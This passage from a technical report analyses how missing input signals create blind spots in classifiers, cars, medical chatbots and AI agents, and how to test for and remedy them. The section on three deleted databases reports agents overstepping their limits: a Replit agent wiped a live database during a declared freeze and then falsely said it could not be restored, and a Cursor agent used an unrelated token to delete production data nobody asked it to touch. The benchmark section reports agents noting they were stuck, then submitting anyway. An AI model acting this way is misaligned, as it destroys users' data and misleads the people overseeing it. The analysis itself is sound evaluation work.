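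The full check has to cover $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs. This is feasible because the classifier is a decision tree with 121 endpoints, each covering a simple range of values for every block. Suppose one endpoint gives "7" when block 1 is dark and block 2 is light, and another gives "9" when both are light. If the system loses block 1, an image with a light block 2 could belong to either endpoint, so the two form a conflicting pair. Comparing every pair of endpoints covers all possible inputs in at most 7,260 comparisons. Only one block turned out to be unnecessary.

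The held-out result was correct for those images, but it relied on blocks that happen to vary together in normal handwriting, and a smudge or a faulty scanner could break that pattern. The full check shows only which blocks the classifier must have to keep giving the same answers, right or wrong, and this classifier was wrong on about 23% of the held-out images. The check can't reveal a signal that was never among the 16 blocks. It also depends on a structure that a reviewer can inspect, which large neural networks lack.

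### What zero failures can exclude

Most tests have to rely on a limited number of trials, and the result that everyone hopes for is no failures at all. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

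The approximation works well once $n$ is above about 30. The failure rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 clean trials, or 0.1% after 3,000.

Small tests rule out very little. The van completed all five trips with its side cameras working, but by the exact formula its failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Comparisons can be more informative. The van failed on both trips with the side cameras blacked out. If the cameras made no difference, the chance that the only two failures in seven trips would both fall on the blacked-out trips is 1 in 21. This is decent evidence that the side views matter, but almost no evidence of how safe the van is with them.

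Ordinary trials may never include the situation in which a missing signal makes the system dangerous. Suppose an animal is under a car on one departure in 10,000. A company that ran 3,000 test departures would have a 74% chance of never encountering one. Its trials would then have shown only that the car leaves the curb safely when nothing is under it.

Staging the situation gets around this. The overall failure rate is

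$$P(\text{animal under the car}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{animal under the car}).$$

If the car passes all 300 staged trials, the second factor is probably below 1%, which would put the overall rate below one in a million departures. Showing the same thing with ordinary departures would take about three million. The calculation also depends on a separate estimate of how often animals get under cars, and any error in that estimate changes the overall rate by the same proportion.

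The 300 trials also have to vary as real cases do. Testing with one dummy in one position 300 times is closer to a single trial, because whatever lets the car detect it once will probably work every time. Trials with a mix of sizes, positions, weather and lighting provide much better evidence, even with fewer repetitions of each.

A blind spot usually shows up quickly in such a test. If the car has no way to detect the dummy and its normal rule is to leave, it will fail on the first trial. Even a system that fails half the time has about a 3% chance of passing five staged trials in a row. So it makes sense to run a few trials of every conflicting pair on the list before running hundreds of any one pair.

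## Language models and agents that know only what they are given

A language model can often get information it lacks, unlike a car with no sensor under its floor, which cannot detect a cat there before it leaves the curb. The model can ask the user, and if it works as an *agent*, with tools for running commands and editing files, it can look things up. Its input is its *context*, the text available to it when it produces the next reply or command. This includes its instructions, the conversation, the files it has opened and the results its tools have returned.

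An agent may still be able to obtain a fact that is absent from its context. Suppose it is about to delete a database that looks unused. Whether a live website depends on it is an *obtainable* fact if the agent can check the database's connections or ask the owner. Suppose also that a colleague started storing client records there this morning and told nobody. If the agent can't contact that colleague and the records look like test data, the fact that they are real is *unobtainable*.

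An agent that fails to seek a fact it could have obtained needs a different repair from one that had no way to obtain the fact. The first agent could have followed the rule "check before deleting" with the inputs it already had, so the fault is in its behavior, and better training or instructions may fix it. The second agent is missing a signal, so it needs a new source of information or an action that is acceptable whatever the fact turns out to be.

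Some cases are harder to classify because the agent could ask for the missing information, but nothing in its context suggests that it should. To catch these cases, it would have to ask every time, like the controller that lost its second hazard sensor.

### People describing symptoms to a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) describes a randomized study run at Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or whatever they normally would at home, which was usually a search engine. Participants imagined being the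 patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the full case names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
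| Model with the full case picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the chatbots did much worse than the models alone. In all three chatbot groups, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

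Incomplete descriptions explain part of this gap, but probably less than half. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the full text and in 69% of conversations, a loss of 26 percentage points. At least 34 more points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The 26 points also include other problems, such as models misreading a message and users asking narrow questions like "Could this be related to stress?" Vague descriptions may also have contributed to the later loss by leading the models to make more wrong suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about a third of the suggestions were correct.

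The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Users never supplied the missing information in 9 of the 30, although with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. One user never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. The user had these facts on the page, so the chatbot could have obtained them by asking. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

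Two users described a case of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o sent that person to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The missing detail doesn't fully explain this error, because the three symptoms both users reported can also mean meningitis, which needs urgent treatment too. GPT-4o misread the information it had, and it could also have asked how the headache began.

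The participants worked from a script, so they couldn't answer questions it didn't cover, and they weren't in pain or frightened. The three models date from 2024 or earlier. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but think it is unclear whether the people using them will also do better.

### Whether models notice, ask or decline

A model that cannot obtain a fact should often decline to give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models do this on 20 datasets, which included questions with missing details, false premises or no known answer. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at declining, on average.

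Models often fail to decline or ask for clarification even when they have detected that a question is unanswerable or ambiguous. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represented whether a problem was solvable, but failed to tell the user when it was not. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models recognized ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but rarely asked for clarification when they had to answer. Adding retrieved documents to the context made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This matters for products that search a company's files before answering, because a document can be on the right subject and still lack the detail needed to answer.

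*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) scores whether a model notices that information is missing separately from whether it declines to answer. Training may partly explain why models answer when they should abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models abstained better when rewarded for reasoning efficiently.

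The most useful test for agents withholds facts that they can get only by asking a person. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed three to five facts from each or made them unclear. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The researchers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. Agents attempted the tasks with all the facts supplied, with facts withheld and nobody to ask, and with facts withheld but a tool for asking a human. Another language model plays the human and reveals a fact only if the question targets it.

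Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the facts, but only 39% when it had to ask for them. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17% on the database tasks and from 67% to 1% on the programming tasks. The models solved almost none of the tasks when they had nobody to ask.

The GPT models rarely asked questions and carried on with wrong assumptions, while Opus 4.6 was more likely to notice that something was missing. In 45% of the failures classed as "alignment" failures, Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. On database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A reviewer therefore can't rely on having the agent list its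 questions before it starts.

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* showed:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |

Opus 4.6 scored only 24% in the benchmark's launch text, so the set-up has probably changed since then. Comparing models within the current table is safer.

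These scores appear to count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, whereas a user may get only one. If every task had the same chance $p$ of success on each attempt, a score of 77% would mean that

$$1 - (1-p)^3 = 0.77,$$

which gives a $p$ of only about 39%. If the agent instead always solved some tasks and never solved the others, its success rate on a single attempt would be 77%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

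Results also depend on the software around the model. When Scale Labs ran the test inside commercial coding products, carefully tuned instructions raised the score of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%, but raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Code only from 3% to 15%. A reviewer should test the product people will use, with its actual instructions and tools.

### Three deleted databases

Sometimes an agent has the decisive fact in its context and acts against it. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the company Replit and had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent still deleted a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives, Fortune (2025) reported. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had violated explicit instructions. The freeze was therefore a misread signal, unless the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context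 and Lemkin's questions put it back. The agent also wrongly wrote that he could not roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), the engineer Alexey Grigorev recounts losing a database in February 2026. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and keeps a list of them in a *state file*. He had switched computers and left that file on the old one. Without it, Terraform's input was the same as if no servers existed, so it began to create duplicates.

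Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file for the agent to use for comparison. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, then said it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. The old file listed his live course platform, so Terraform deleted it, along with two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups.

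Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the set-up mistake on the new computer, which left the automation with incorrect information about what was real. That explains the duplicates, but the deletion came after the missing file had arrived. By then the agent had unpacked a list of the live servers, so it may already have had the information it needed in its context. If not, it could have checked by displaying what the command would delete before running it. Grigorev also didn't know that the agent had swapped the files.

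In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car-rental businesses. According to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in *staging*, a separate environment for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by using an access token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, but the volume held live data.

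Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together, the two accounts make it possible to classify each fact.

| Fact that mattered | Who or what could supply it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The volume held live data | Probably Railway's platform, or Crane | Obtainable, not sought |
| Nobody had requested a deletion | The agent's own task | Present, ignored |
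| Deleting a volume also deletes the backups stored in it | Railway's documentation | Obtainable, not sought |
| Railway had separate offsite backups | Railway's staff | Probably unobtainable for the agent |

Crane lacked information too, because Railway's set-up process did not warn him that the token he had created to manage web domains could also delete data. Railway later recovered the database, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether it could.

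The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause because the model produced it after the event, in response to an accusing question. The command it ran and the instructions it had are better evidence. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. Read literally, that rule wouldn't cover a request to Railway, but the agent's task didn't call for deleting anything.

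In a similar incident, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). To classify such a case, a reviewer needs the agent's full log, including which files it opened and whether it looked for other copies before deleting the cut.

### Preparing the context and testing with facts withheld

The desk audit gives the reviewer a list of facts the task requires. For a language model, the reviewer can mark each fact as already in the context, available from a tool or file, known only to a person, or out of reach. Facts in the second group are worth looking up with the agent's own permissions, because the agent may not have access to a database that staff can read.

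Facts that the staff know but the agent can't query should go into its context from the start. For a coding agent, these might include which systems are live, when a freeze begins and ends, and when somebody last restored a backup successfully. In Heng's test of the shared setting, adding one sentence restored a perfect score.

But written notes go out of date. A note that calls a server "staging" becomes false as soon as somebody connects customers to that server. It is safer for the delete tool to report the server's current use when the agent calls it. Agents also sometimes ignore their context, as the Replit case suggests. Crane argues that the hosting platform should enforce the limits, because instructions to a model are only advice.

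The reviewer can then test the system by withholding decisive facts. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a simple way to build such a test. Its researchers start with a question whose answer is known, remove a critical detail such as a dosage range, and list every point the model would have to recover. A reviewer can do the same with real tasks from the job and run each one in the three conditions that HiL-Bench uses. Let $F$ be the success rate with full information, $N$ the rate with facts withheld and nobody to ask, and $A$ the rate with facts withheld but available on request. The share of the loss that the system recovers by asking is

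$$\frac{A - N}{F - N}.$$

If $N$ is assumed to be zero, Opus 4.6 recovered about 43% of the loss on database tasks and 14% on programming tasks. If $F$ is low, the system has some other problem. If $N$ is almost as high as $F$, either the withheld facts made little difference or the system could infer them.

The test should include some tasks with no missing information, to reveal needless questions, and some in which the human replies "I don't know", to show whether the system declines or takes a cautious action. Scores should depend on what the system does, since models sometimes write that they are unsure and then proceed anyway. For an agent that can delete things, the test can run in an isolated copy of the company's systems, with a realistic imitation of the live database.

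At least some of the test users should be real people. Bean and colleagues repeated their study with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than the real participants did, and their results on individual scenarios had no relationship to those of real people. A test that relies on simulated users, as HiL-Bench does, may therefore miss the ways real users describe things badly or misunderstand the reply.

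### The cost of asking

An agent that asks about everything is slower than doing the work by hand. Trinh and colleagues therefore score *precision*, the share of questions that target a real gap, as well as *recall*, the share of gaps that the agent asks about. They combine the two as

$$\frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, which gives a score of 14.5%. The researchers trained a smaller model with a reward for each useful question and a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one. It learned to ask better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

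The score treats all gaps as equally important, which is a poor fit for agents that can do serious damage. If an assumption is wrong with probability $p$, a wrong assumption costs $L$ and a question costs $c$, asking is worthwhile when

$$p \times L > c.$$

Suppose answering a question takes someone two minutes. If a wrong guess about a column name takes 20 minutes to fix, the agent should ask only when it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess about a live database takes 100 hours to fix, it should ask whenever that chance is above 1 in 3,000. An overconfident model will underestimate its chance of being wrong, so for deletions it is safer to require a check every time than to rely on the model's estimate.

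Making mistakes reversible reduces $L$, so fewer questions are worth asking. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its programming interface so that users can undo a deletion for 48 hours, as they already could on its website. People may also answer more carefully when they get fewer questions, because those who receive dozens of requests a day tend to approve them without reading.

Asking more questions also reduces users' privacy. A medical chatbot that asked everyone about their medicines, pregnancies, mental health and living arrangements would miss fewer decisive facts, but its operator would hold sensitive information even about users who only had a sore throat, and a leak or court order could expose it. Some people would lie or stop answering, which could make the advice worse. Agents raise a similar problem when they search files on their own, since a folder that contains a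 useful fact may also contain other people's records or, as at PocketOS, a powerful access token.

Shah and colleagues' measure of decision value suggests that the system should ask for a fact only if some possible answer would change what it does. The question "Did the headache start suddenly?" meets this condition if the answer could change the advice. A request for an exact date of birth usually doesn't, because an age range is enough. Asking only when a symptom makes a fact relevant also means that most users never have to disclose it.

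It is harder to decide how long to keep the answers. Deleting them after each conversation protects the user, but the chatbot has to ask again next time. Someone who mentioned taking a blood thinner in March may not think to mention it after hitting their head in June.

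## Choosing between a new signal, narrower use and human backup

Once a reviewer has confirmed a blind spot, the company can supply the missing signal, keep the system out of situations where the signal matters, have a person who can observe the missing fact back up the system, or accept the risk. Asking a chatbot user one more question takes a few seconds, but fitting a sensor to every car in a fleet is far more expensive, and so is paying someone to watch each car. A rough calculation helps narrow the choice.

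### What a signal is worth

Simas's two-sensor controller averages (4 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3.5 points over its four equally likely states. Without the second sensor, $x_2$, it wrongly brakes in state 01, and the average falls to (4 + 0 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3.0. The sensor therefore adds 0.5 points per decision, and if its costs are equivalent to more than that, it is better to leave it out.

That value depends on how often the states occur. If state 00 has probability $p$ and state 01 has probability $q$, a controller without $x_2$ has to give up either the points for braking correctly, $4p$, or the points for steering correctly, $2q$. It will give up whichever is smaller, so the signal is worth

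$$\min(4p,\ 2q).$$

If state 01 came up once in 100 decisions instead of once in four, and state 00 stayed common, the sensor would be worth only 0.02 points.

Real sensors also give wrong readings. If $x_2$ is wrong with probability $e$ in every state, the expected score is $3.5 - 1.5e$. A sensor that is wrong more than a third of the time is worse than no sensor, unless the controller ignores it.

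Now add a rare, severe harm. Suppose that braking wrongly in state 01 causes a crash once in 1,000 times, and that a crash counts as −10,000 points. Wrong braking then averages −10 instead of 0, and the score with an imperfect sensor becomes $3.5 - 4e$. The table compares five options under these invented but consistent assumptions:

- The new sensor misreads 10% of the time and costs 0.1 points per decision.
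- A person answers whenever $x_1 = 0$, is wrong 2% of the time and costs 0.6 points per question.
- Narrower use gives up 30% of all decisions, including every case of state 01, and scores nothing for them.

| Option | Score without crashes | Score with rare crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the controller alone | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Always steer when $x_1 = 0$ | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Add the sensor | 3.25 | 3.00 |
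| Ask a person | 3.17 | 3.12 |
| Narrow the use | 2.80 | 2.80 |

Once crashes are counted, leaving the controller unchanged drops from third place to last, and human backup ranks above the new sensor. Changing the rule to "always steer" then scores two points better than leaving the controller unchanged and needs no new hardware, although it looks wasteful when crashes are ignored. It could serve as a stopgap while engineers develop something better.

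People will disagree about counting a crash as −10,000, but the sensor and the person tie at −4,000, so the choice between them is the same at −10,000 as at −20,000. The sensor's error rate matters more. With a crash at −10,000, the sensor would be the better choice if it misread less than 7% of the time.

### False alarms and new faults

Alarms for a rare danger are usually false. Suppose again that an animal is under a driverless car on one departure in 10,000, and that a new sensor detects 99% of animals but gives a false alarm on one departure in 1,000. Over a million departures, it would detect 99 animals and raise about 1,000 false alarms. That is tolerable if each false alarm only keeps the car at the curb for ten seconds, but it would be much worse if each one prompted an airliner's pilots to climb.

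A UK Civil Aviation Authority study of aircraft terrain warnings from April 2005 to March 2006 found that British airlines could expect about 26 "hard" warnings per million flights, according to FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots*. Hard warnings call for an immediate response. False and nuisance warnings were about seven times as frequent as genuine ones. FlightGlobal also reported that Honeywell, which makes most of these systems, analyzed 500,000 flights from 2005 and estimated up to 60 warnings per million departures.

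The authority feared that so many false warnings would make pilots slow to react. In its own flight recordings, crews responded in good time to all 12 genuine warnings, but so small a sample is consistent with as many as 22% of responses being late. The warnings are so rare that a pilot who makes 15,000 flights has only about a one-in-three chance of getting one, so any distrust would have to come mostly from colleagues' stories or milder alerts. NBAA, a US business aviation association, later surveyed pilots about slow responses. By then there were signs that some pilots doubted the warnings or thought they had more time than they did.

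Better upkeep can prevent many of the false warnings. Don Bateman, who developed the system, attributed about two-thirds of the unwanted ones to errors in the database, which Honeywell corrected three times a year for free. Operators still have to install the updates. In 2006 a Mexicana airliner without a free software upgrade clipped power lines 0.6 nautical miles from a runway, and its crew got no alert. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) put unwanted alerts at less than one per 20,000 flights, or 50 per million, on aircraft equipped as recommended. This upper limit is between the British and Honeywell figures, though the three counts may not cover the same kinds of alert.

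The benefit of the terrain database was probably much larger than the nuisance of unnecessary climbs. An Airbus study that NBAA cites found that the rate of airliners flying into terrain under control fell by 89% between 1999 and 2019, from 0.18 to 0.02 per million flight hours. The database would be worth the nuisance even if it accounts for only part of that fall.

False alarms can come from a missing signal. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, examined 36,689 occasions when TCAS instructed pilots near five large US urban areas. About three-quarters probably involved aircraft following normal, safe procedures. In most of these cases, the aircraft were 500 feet apart vertically, a standard separation that TCAS treats as too close. Others arose when an aircraft was climbing or descending toward an altitude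 1,000 feet from another aircraft's. TCAS has no data on whether the crew intends to level off, so it assumes the aircraft will keep climbing or descending.

Suppressing all TCAS alerts about normally spaced aircraft would be risky, because crews have little time to react if an aircraft 500 feet away starts to climb or descend. The designers instead made most of these alerts mild. In 90% of encounters between two level aircraft 500 feet apart, TCAS only told the crew not to change their path. Only about 15% of the alerts linked to normal spacing required a climb or descent. Designers of other systems could also reserve drastic actions for stronger evidence and use a brief pause or a message when the evidence is weaker.

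A new signal can also fail in ways that the old system could not. The terrain database is useful only if the aircraft's position is right, and false GPS signals, now common near conflict zones, can corrupt that position. According to AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024), the terrain warning system does not work correctly after such an attack, even once genuine GPS returns. OpsGroup's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* describes false alerts hours later and many crews switching the system off, which brings back the original blind spot. Hunt reported in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that false "pull up" warnings were still alarming crews in 2026.

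Interference can also come from friendly sources. On March 1, 2025, several flights near Reagan National Airport received false collision alerts. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz blamed counter-drone tests by the Navy and the Secret Service on a frequency similar to the one TCAS uses. The acting head of the FAA confirmed this account to Cruz, according to FlightGlobal, but Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reported that the Secret Service denied involvement.

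Some signals exist only if someone else transmits them. TCAS monitors only aircraft with an active transponder, as Wagner explained to the NTSB, and the surveillance system at LaGuardia had the same problem with vehicles that had no transponder. Before choosing such a signal, a reviewer should find out what share of the relevant traffic transmits it and how the system handles the rest.

### Narrower use needs a limit that people can follow

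Narrowing the intended use loses little if the excluded situations are unimportant, but it works only if people respect the limit. In the controller example with rare crashes, the score falls from 2.80 to 2.57 if users break the limit in a tenth of the excluded decisions.

Written warnings are weak protection. Some users relied on the consumer heart monitor during a heart attack even though its label said it did not detect them. Professionals can also misunderstand limits, which is why the FDA wrote to healthcare providers about the brain-scan software mentioned earlier. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), explains that the software only moves suspicious scans up a specialist's reading list. Some of these products do not cover every artery in the brain, and none can rule out a blockage.

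The same letter also describes a limit that nobody has to remember. The software never removes a scan from the list, so a specialist still reads the scans it does not flag. A scan showing a blockage in an artery the software does not cover might only have to wait behind flagged ones. A doctor could still cause harm by treating the absence of a flag as a diagnosis. Building the limit into the workflow is therefore better than printing it in the manual, but a hospital still has to check that doctors don't act before the specialist has read the scan.

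The limit must also depend on something the system or its user can observe. A company can keep a driverless car within certain streets because the car can detect its location. The company can't enforce "do not leave the curb when a cat is underneath", because the car would need the missing signal to obey. A usable limit might be "in this parking lot, do not leave without a staff check", which is stricter than necessary but possible to follow.

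### Human backup

A human backup is useful only if the person can observe the fact the system misses, give it proper weight and act in time. The Washington and LaGuardia collisions show how little time may be left after an alert or a controller's order. Remote operators also commonly have only the system's own camera views, which means they have no independent source of information.

The best evidence on how people use what they know comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI had no access to the history, which included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for the scan. The researchers compared each assessment with the pooled opinion of five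 senior specialists.

The history brought the radiologists' assessments 4.0% closer to that standard, so the missing signal mattered, but only modestly. The AI's predictions made no significant difference on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions helped when they gave a disease a very low probability, but made the radiologists less accurate when the probability was intermediate. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

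Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. This is a problem for the usual plan of showing a person the AI's answer and letting them correct it. Training might help, since they also estimated that many more cases would suit a radiologist with AI help if radiologists combined the information correctly. The study used specialists' pooled opinion as its standard rather than confirmed diagnoses, but the results held under several other versions of that standard.

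*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on algorithms when their own insights were more valuable, and too little when they were not.

Advice can also stop people from looking for the missing fact. Suppose a doctor thinks there is an even chance that a patient has a disease, and orders a perfect test because guessing would be too risky. An AI tool now accurately puts the chance at 10% for half of such patients and 90% for the other half. If a 10% risk of error is acceptable to the doctor, the doctor stops ordering the test, and errors rise from none to one patient in ten. The tool's correct information has made the decisions worse, although it has saved the cost of the tests.

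In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) analyze this effect for a decision-maker who can buy information of any precision, at a price that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. They find that advice can make final decisions worse on average when there are three possible states of the world, but not when there are only two. In their example, a treatment helps greatly in a severe illness, helps slightly in a mild one, and does harm in a third condition. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to stop testing when a test would still have been valuable. The result is purely theoretical, but the doctor in the model reasons without error, so training in the use of AI would not remove the problem.

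It is also hard to choose which cases to send to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes the problem as deciding when to defer without access to the expert's extra information. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) offers a method that, in theory, does better than either the algorithm or the people alone. The guarantee assumes a limit on how strongly unrecorded facts influenced past decisions, and the records can't confirm that limit.

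### Why confidence thresholds often fail

A common design lets a system act when its confidence is above some threshold and otherwise hands the case to a person. This often fails to protect against blind spots. Suppose that when $x_1 = 0$, the controller is in state 00 95% of the time and in state 01 the other 5%. It brakes with 95% confidence and is well *calibrated*, meaning that 95% of the decisions it makes with that confidence are right. But it is also 95% confident in state 01, where braking is always wrong.

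No threshold can separate the two. Confidence is some function $c$ of the input, so for a conflicting pair $x$ and $x'$,

$$\Omega(x) = \Omega(x') \quad \Rightarrow \quad c(\Omega(x)) = c(\Omega(x')).$$

With a threshold of 90%, the controller accepts every wrong decision. Raising the threshold to 96% makes it decline them all, along with 19 correct decisions for each wrong one.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) discusses the underlying problem that one person belongs to many groups with different risks. Among everyone whose heart monitor shows a normal rhythm, very few are having a heart attack. The share is much higher among those who also have crushing chest pain, but a monitor that has no information about the pain can only report the lower figure.

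*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) provides some experimental support for this distinction. Doku tested confidence thresholds, below which a system declines to act, on movie recommendations, online shopping and hospital triage. Raising the threshold should raise accuracy on the remaining cases, and it nearly always did when the uncertainty came from having too little data. When the movie data had drifted over time, accuracy failed to rise three times with a confidence measure based on the number of past ratings, as often as with declining cases at random. With measures based on recency or disagreement between several models, it failed to rise once or twice. These counts are small, but they suggest that the confidence measure has to relate to the cause of the error.

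Declining can still help when a missing signal leaves the system with low confidence. In the original controller, states 00 and 01 are equally common, so confidence is only 50% when $x_1 = 0$, and an 80% threshold would make the controller decline. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) calls this *ambiguity rejection* and contrasts it with *novelty rejection*, in which a system declines because the input is unlike its training data. Novelty rejection helps with a missing signal only if the missing fact tends to come with something unusual in the input.

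The third circumstance is a harm severe enough to justify declining often. Under Chow's rule, a system should decline when its confidence is below $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ can stand for the harm from declining as a share of the harm from an error. If an error is 100 times as bad as a delay, the threshold is 99%, and the controller should decline every case with $x_1 = 0$ because it is only 95% sure. But if state 01 never appeared in the training data, the controller would be almost certain about braking and would not decline at all.

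All of this assumes that the fallback is better than the system. Handing a case to someone who also lacks the missing fact only adds delay. Declining cases can also be unfair. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that declining low-confidence cases raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups, because accuracy rose most for groups where it was already high. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that when a system declines some cases, some people get a decision made with AI help and others get one made without it.

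### Accepting a known blind spot

One reason to accept a blind spot is that the alternative usually has blind spots too. The first ground-proximity warning system could not detect a mountain ahead, but airliners were safer with it than without it. TCAS gives no commands close to the ground because its designers judged that needless commands there would be worse than none. Holding back a system until it has no known gaps leaves people with whatever it was meant to replace, which may be more dangerous.

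This argument depends on a fair comparison, and an average can hide which patients are worse off. Suppose current practice harms 2% of 10,000 patients. A new tool would lower the risk to 1% for 9,000 of them but raise it to 4% for the other 1,000 because it lacks a signal.

| Policy | Harmed in the larger group | Harmed in the smaller group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep current practice | 180 | 20 | 200 |
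| Use the tool for everyone | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Use the tool only for the larger group | 90 | 20 | 110 |

Using the tool for everyone prevents 70 injuries but doubles the smaller group's risk. If staff can tell which group a patient belongs to, limiting the tool to the larger group is better overall and leaves nobody worse off. The choice is hard only when neither the tool nor the staff can tell. Pulse oximeters are an easier case because a doctor who knows a reading may be too high can order a blood test.

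Rejecting the tool whenever any group does worse, as some people would, is too strict, because almost any large change harms somebody who would otherwise have been safe, and here 70 people would lose their health if the tool were rejected. But the objection is a serious one when the people at risk gain little from the system and had no say in it. A pedestrian gets nothing from someone else's cheaper taxi ride but does benefit if the taxi is less likely than a human driver to hit people, so the company should have to show that it is. The company should also repeat the comparison when a remedy becomes cheaper, since a gap that was reasonable to accept when no sensor existed is much harder to defend once one is on sale.

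| What the reviewer found | Remedy to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One cautious action is acceptable in both situations | Change the rule | How much useful work the system gives up |
| The fact is already on board or cheap to measure | New signal | False alarms per genuine one, and what happens when the signal fails |
| People can recognize the risky situations beforehand | Narrower use, enforced by the design | How often users go past the limit |
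| A person can observe the fact in time | Human backup | Whether that person acts on it in staged trials |
| Past data show that the same input often needs different actions | Declining below a threshold | Whether the fallback is better, for each group |
| None of these is practical | Accept the gap only if the people at risk are safer than under the alternative | The comparison for each group, not just the average |

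## Release rules and monitoring after release

After choosing a remedy, a company still needs a *deployment review*, which decides whether it may release the system and under what limits. Rules for medical devices, AI sold in the European Union, driverless cars and aircraft already affect what a reviewer checks, and all of them cover the data a system receives. None requires a separate list of the decisive facts the system does not receive, although each has broader requirements that could reveal such facts.

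### What the rules require about inputs

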